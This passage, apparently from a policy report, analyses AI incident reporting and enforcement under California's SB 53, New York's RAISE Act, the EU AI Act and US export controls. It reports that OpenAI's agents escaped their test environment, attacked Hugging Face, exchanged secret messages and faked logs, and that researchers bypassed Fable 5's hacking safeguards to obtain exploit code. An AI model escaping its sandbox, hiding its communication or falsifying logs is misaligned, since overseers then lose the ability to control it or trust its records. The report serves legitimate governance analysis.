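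The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and that this attack fell far short of causing mass injury or enormous losses. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes conducting cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. The law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer can defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it.

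Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month, so they were not part of the public evidence available to him. Cal OES does not seem to have changed its position. Its spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers never intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

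The secret messages and faked logs might have been reportable even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. If so, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered the deception. Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular activity as early as May, though it is unclear how much OpenAI understood at that point.

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because a developer must first have reason to believe that an event fits one of the four categories. In the EU, the main dispute is whether the Act applies to a model before its release. This problem doesn't arise in California, where the law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it and requires developers to report incidents whether or not the model is on sale. However, California's law requires too much harm before a developer must report an incident. The EU's Code requires much less, but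 the Act it rests on may not apply to models that are still in the laboratory.

### What California has received

No critical safety incident report to California is publicly known. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, so Hugging Face could have submitted one itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

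No filings are publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so some may exist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual report may show whether anyone is. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the later-disclosed break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or the takeover of the German website, so a developer that complied fully might have had nothing to file.

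OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and his office replies that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

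### Learning from incidents or punishing them

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and dams, to see what might work for AI. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- its purpose
- who reports and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents
- how close to actual harm an event must come
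- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

A reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies responsible for harm, and this choice affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. A regulator is unlikely to get candid voluntary reports if it fines the people who send them. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

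SB 53 mixes the two aims. The legislature wanted early information about emerging risks, and it made reporting mandatory so that companies could not withhold it. The penalty for failing to report encourages companies to file. But a large developer can also be liable for breaking its own safety framework, and an honest incident report might show that it did. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. When it is unclear whether an event meets the definition of an incident, a company's lawyers may well advise against filing.

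Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Mission Local reports that California's Attorney General announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Other developers will have noticed this, although OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long once Hugging Face was investigating.

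Arnold and Llerena would make reporting broader but less burdensome. They think developers should report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. At present, before a developer knows if it must report, it has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, which are questions an investigation should answer. Under their approach, a company in an emergency could send a simple notice and give the details later. Officials would need the power to ask follow-up questions, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the company took to notice.

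### Near misses and the example of aviation

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues which found that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report near misses. The deception category in SB 53 comes closest to such a requirement, but it covers only one kind of warning sign.

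Gomez and colleagues also found that neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. For example, if an unsupervised model stole $30 million from each of 40 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion. But if each theft counted as a separate incident under SB 53, none would reach the $1 billion threshold.

According to Wei and Heim, the main lesson from aviation is to collect reports from many kinds of people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7% that had already been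 submitted elsewhere.

Evidence about AI incidents is similarly scattered. The engineer running a test may see an odd log entry, a cloud company may see unusual traffic, and the victim may see only an intruder. California's portal can take reports from all of them, but the law doesn't create separate channels for each group. The comparison with bird strikes is also limited, because a pilot usually knows when a bird has hit the plane, while a developer may not notice that an agent has evaded its monitoring.

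Most other countries have not reached the point of making these design choices. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Of the 105 records they tagged to serious incident reporting, 78 were confirmed absences, meaning they looked for a particular kind of provision and established that it didn't exist. One jurisdiction can account for several records, so the figure doesn't show how many countries lack a reporting duty.

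The reporting duties that do exist mostly use channels built for other purposes. They tend to fall on businesses that regulators already supervised, or on those that buy and use AI, rather than on the company that trained the model. A bank might therefore have to report that an AI tool had failed, while the model's developer, who could more easily find out why, would not have to report it.

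## Enforcement and penalties

In the EU, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission can question a provider, test its model, require changes, take the model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California and New York can impose only much smaller penalties, and the Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws.

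### The AI Office's powers

The powers become more severe from one step to the next, though the Commission doesn't always have to take every step.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None needed | Discuss problems and ask for improvements | None |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers | The information must be necessary to assess compliance |
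| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, with access to its inner workings | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| Required mitigation | Article 93 | Tell the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | Limit the model's sale or take it off the market | "Necessary and appropriate" |
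| Fine | Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach |

If officials worried that the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples couldn't keep its agents inside their test environment, they would normally start by talking to the company. The company can't be fined for a vague answer at this stage.

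According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Once it has made such a request, the Commission can fine the provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model complies with the Act. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

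If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code and access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it can make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests, to keep them confidential. METR had far less access than this for its October review of Anthropic's risk report.

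The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared staff, ownership and resources. The rule doesn't automatically exclude people who used to work for AI companies. A provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

The next step is to require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page says the Commission may "request" measures, but a provider can be fined for ignoring the request. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue, in which a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer its own solution. In the example, the company might promise to run its hacking tests only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close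 the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model first, restrict its sale, or rely on the threat of a fine for breaching Article 55.

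Withdrawal and recall are the most severe measures, and they work better on models that a provider runs on its own servers than on open models that people have already downloaded.

### How large a fine can be

For a company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with €40 million in sales could in theory be fined more than a third of its turnover, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

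The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum fine can rise sharply from one year to the next in such a fast-growing industry. If a company's turnover rose from €10 billion in 2026 to €50 billion in 2027, the maximum would be €300 million for a fine imposed in 2027 and €1.5 billion for one imposed in 2028. This assumes that the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition law.

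The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules for GPAI models, answering a request badly or not at all, ignoring a required measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or during a structured dialogue. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce, or increase it.

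Christoph notes that the maximum is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act for online platforms (6%).

### From investigation to decision

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it opens proceedings, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and experts acting for the provider can usually see the unredacted file, but they may not share it with their client.

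The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it stops. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. If a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends another request in October 2029, the deadline moves to October 2034. Further steps could extend it to October 2036 at the latest, unless a court case suspends the period.

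If a case takes five to ten years, the provider may have retired the model long before it ends, and a fine would then punish the company without making that model any safer. In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence of a breach, which is evidence that looks sufficient before the provider has answered it.

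### Older models and unreleased ones

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as activeMind.legal's *Article 111* shows. The extension doesn't cover their newer models. It matters less as providers retire their older models, but businesses that still build on those models may have to wait until August 2027 for the documentation.

It is less clear whether the Commission can act before a model's release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models arises here too.

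The interim measures come closest to a power over unreleased models, because they include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". For example, the Commission could try to stop a release announced for next week if it had evidence that the company had never assessed the model's risks. But it would need to show both an apparent breach and an urgent danger, so it couldn't block a model merely because testing was still under way.

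A provider could also challenge the legal basis of such an order. The power appears in the Commission's procedural rules, while the Act provides only for the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability. No court has settled the point.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and the Commission confirmed them publicly on 29 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Cornelißen, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the Office. One set of questions concerned safety and security, and another copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title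 suggested. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

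The Commission treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently at first. It was already talking to both about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and it made formal requests after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting the same day on loss of control and on how well people can monitor new models.

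Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, which is accurate in the ordinary sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

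By 6 December, the Commission had issued no fine or other formal decision and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings over the attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations could open as early as this month. The companies would probably argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, so the case might settle that question before addressing their safety practices.

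Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Companies can offer access for testing voluntarily, as Anthropic did earlier with a Mythos model, so these tests don't mean that the Commission has used Article 92.

### Is the Office too slow?

The European Commission's AI Office calls dialogue its "first tool of choice". It says that a year of technical discussions helped providers improve their practices, and that it will use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. There is a good practical case for this approach, because a company that agrees there is a problem can fix a weak test environment in weeks, whereas a contested decision could take years. Engineers may also speak more openly before lawyers take over.

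Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they asked for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance by verifying how much compute a company used or rerunning its tests.

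In a parliamentary answer given before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported the figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forty people is little more than one for each company that received a request in August, and the unit also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. Christoph cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030.

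The Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly the Commission usually begins enforcing a new law. Its rules for the largest online platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved at about the same pace, with a smaller and less experienced team.

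The Office isn't slow by that standard. The stronger criticism is that its dialogues are private, so if a provider promises to improve its tests, outsiders can't see what it promised or whether it followed through. Binding commitments under Article 93 would help, particularly if the Commission published them. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

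### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also relies on others to report problems. A company that builds on a model can complain about the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The recruitment-software company, for instance, could report that its supplier refuses to hand over the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones. If only a few customers have the same dispute, the supplier might guess who complained, so a company that can't easily switch models may decide not to complain.

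Members of the public have no direct way to complain about models. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so a photographer who thinks a provider's training summary is false can't use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the photographer might be able to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs help with its own work. This reading of the Act is untested.

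If a majority of the scientific panel's 60 members vote to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Employees may have the best information. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with a provider send documents anonymously in any EU language. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the sender's identity. Legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), more than eight months after the tool opened. But an employee in the United States who loses a job after contacting the Commission would probably need to rely on American law.

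### State penalties and protection for employees

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

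Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million and each later one as much as $3 million. Failing to file a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day.

These amounts are tiny for the largest developers. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. For the smallest company in this group, with revenue just above $500 million, it is 0.2%. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations by the $50 billion company to reach the 3% of revenue that the EU can fine it for a single violation. A lawsuit can still hurt a developer through bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents in court. However, SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model or take it off the market.

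SB 53's protection for employees may be more useful than its penalties. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use contracts to prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

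Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must inform their directors and officers of the reports at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for directors and officers to claim later that they were unaware of the problems reported.

The main limit on these whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a sales manager who learned that the company had ignored a failed test would have to rely on more general laws. New York's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public safety.

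### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

SB 53 would be an awkward basis for that allegation because it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and Cal OES had already concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The state could use SB 53 if it showed that OpenAI broke its published framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

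In a negligence case, a court typically considers whether harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable company would have taken more care. A claim under this kind of general law wouldn't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident or its limit on penalties. The state would have to show what precautions OpenAI owed to outsiders and which of them it failed to take. A ruling on this could affect how every developer runs dangerous tests, including developers too small for SB 53's penalties.

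### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration regards state AI laws as an obstacle to competing with China. Republican attempts to pass a moratorium on them in Congress failed in 2025, and on 11 December that year the president signed an executive order against them. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe its main instructions:

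- The Justice Department is to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department is to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
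- White House advisers are to draft a law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The order doesn't cancel any state law, because a president can't repeal a state's statutes. Each of its instructions depends on action by a court, an agency with the necessary legal power, or Congress. The "truthful outputs" argument also seems a poor fit for SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents and report incidents but doesn't regulate the content of their models' outputs. A federal disclosure standard would threaten the state laws more directly, if the Federal Communications Commission has the authority to impose one, because it would cover the same subject.

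The order has not deterred the states so far. New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois passed its own law in July. Klapper and colleagues expected states to resist on constitutional grounds. They noted that several prominent Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed federal preemption of state laws on subjects such as child safety.

Congress could override state laws much more securely. The bipartisan discussion draft from June would do so temporarily and create a federal framework in their place. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A law that removed state rules without replacing them looks unlikely to pass in the new Congress. A compromise is more plausible, since developers want one set of rules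 and many Democrats want federal duties.

The effect of a federal override would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode the California, New York and Illinois laws completely, developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports or notify a state of incidents. New York's filing requirements and Illinois's audit requirements would also end, and employees would lose their protection under SB 53. Only voluntary arrangements would remain at the federal level unless Congress added duties of its own.

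If a federal law overrode state AI statutes, American developers that sell in Europe would still have to send documents to the AI Office. Most of those documents are confidential, so the American public would lose more information than European regulators would. General state laws on negligence and fraud would probably survive a narrow override aimed at AI statutes, so California might still be able to sue over an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A broader law that barred states from regulating AI development in any form could prevent such lawsuits too.

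## US government review before release

The Trump administration has set up its own pre-release review of advanced models while trying to displace state AI laws. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, makes the review voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back most of a launch at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right now call the result a licensing system.

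### What the order says

The order was nearly abandoned in May, when the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had reportedly passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The order President Trump signed in June allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in the leaked draft.

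Under Section 3 of the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies share results with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning where the threshold is. As the order is worded, the test considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

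A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early to improve their own security.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give its model to partners on 1 June 2027, the government's access could begin on 2 May. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public release could come much more than 30 days after the government's access begins.

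The order gives little detail on what officials do with a model once they have it. It sets no standard the model must meet and doesn't oblige the government to give the developer a verdict. The main purpose appears to be defensive. If a new model can find flaws in a bank's software, the bank will want to fix them before criminals can use the same model. Another part of the order therefore directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

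Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what agencies can do under Section 3, but Section 5 preserves any powers they have under other laws, including export-control law. Section 5 also states that the order gives nobody enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue on the basis of the order.

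### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies. The White House does not plan to publish it, and only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

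Most of what is known comes from people at those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) quotes anonymously. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" sounds broader than the order's cyber test, but unlike the order, the framework excludes open models.

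Excluding open models leaves a large gap because nobody can recall them after release. The day after Axios reported the exclusion, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Several offices would take part in a review. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Tests are more realistic at that stage because the model's safeguards should be in place, but the developer has less time to retrain it if the testers find a problem.

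Companies outside the meetings know much less. Some in the industry fear that these companies won't volunteer for a review they know so little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In September it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would examine its model, or what counted as a covered frontier model (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)).

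The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with the leading developers. Administration officials have told it to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they implement the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

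On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the review. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) does not ask for the classified benchmarks. An official had already acknowledged that the framework itself is unclassified. The complaint argues that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they may duplicate its work or miss the same problems.

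### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company then had 90 minutes to withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026)).

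The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could legally have kept serving American users, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

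Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, and said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch.

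*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If so, a foreign intelligence service could still get everything this bypass offered from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials may also have feared that someone would soon find a wider bypass that exposed the abilities of Mythos 5.

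The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable 5 remained blocked even though it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could approve a list of institutions but not the general public.

On 30 June the department removed the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic as the basis for the decision: to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances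 changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which CAISI tested. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public in late June. Citing security concerns, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No legal order requiring the restriction is publicly known.

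On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. It expected to release the model widely within weeks, and said the government supported this plan unless further testing raised concerns (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). No other condition for the wider release is known, and neither OpenAI nor the government has published what would have counted as a concern.

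OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of government review becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company had agreed to the review because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability".

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the government had given OpenAI a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July.

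| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Is-informed letter under export-control law | None known; a request from two White House offices |
| Stated reason | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Start of restriction | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| End of restriction | Controls lifted 30 June; access restored 1 July | 9 July |
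| Condition for release | Commitments on security, reporting and future models | No concerns in further testing, according to OpenAI |

Both cases happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works. Under a settled process, Anthropic might not have faced a 90-minute deadline. But the framework leaves the Commerce Department's export powers in place, and officials could use them again after a voluntary review.

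### Whether export-control law covers an online model

The June order cites no particular statute as the basis for the review. It hardly needs one while the review is voluntary, because companies are free to show the government their models. The government would need authority from Congress to force them to take part. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order was based on a statute, but it did not stop companies from releasing models.

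The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used "is-informed" letters to require licences from American companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before the Anthropic directive, it had never required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

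According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia.

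The letter's first legal difficulty is that a model may not be something the department can control. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A missile engine's blueprint fits this definition because it is needed to build the engine. The letter didn't identify any item that requires Fable 5 to make or use. Biden-era export rules covered a model's weights, which someone could copy and take abroad, but not the model itself.

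It is also doubtful that using a model online is an export. When a lawyer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on a server in the United States and the lawyer receives a few paragraphs of text. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export law if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Businesses have relied on those opinions for years, and the department still has them on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

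The department has a better argument for controlling model outputs. If a model writes working attack code for someone abroad, that code crosses the border. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been concerned with such outputs rather than claiming power over AI models in general. That concern could justify requiring a licence for dangerous outputs, but it is a poor reason to stop a lawyer in Toronto from using a model to summarise a contract.

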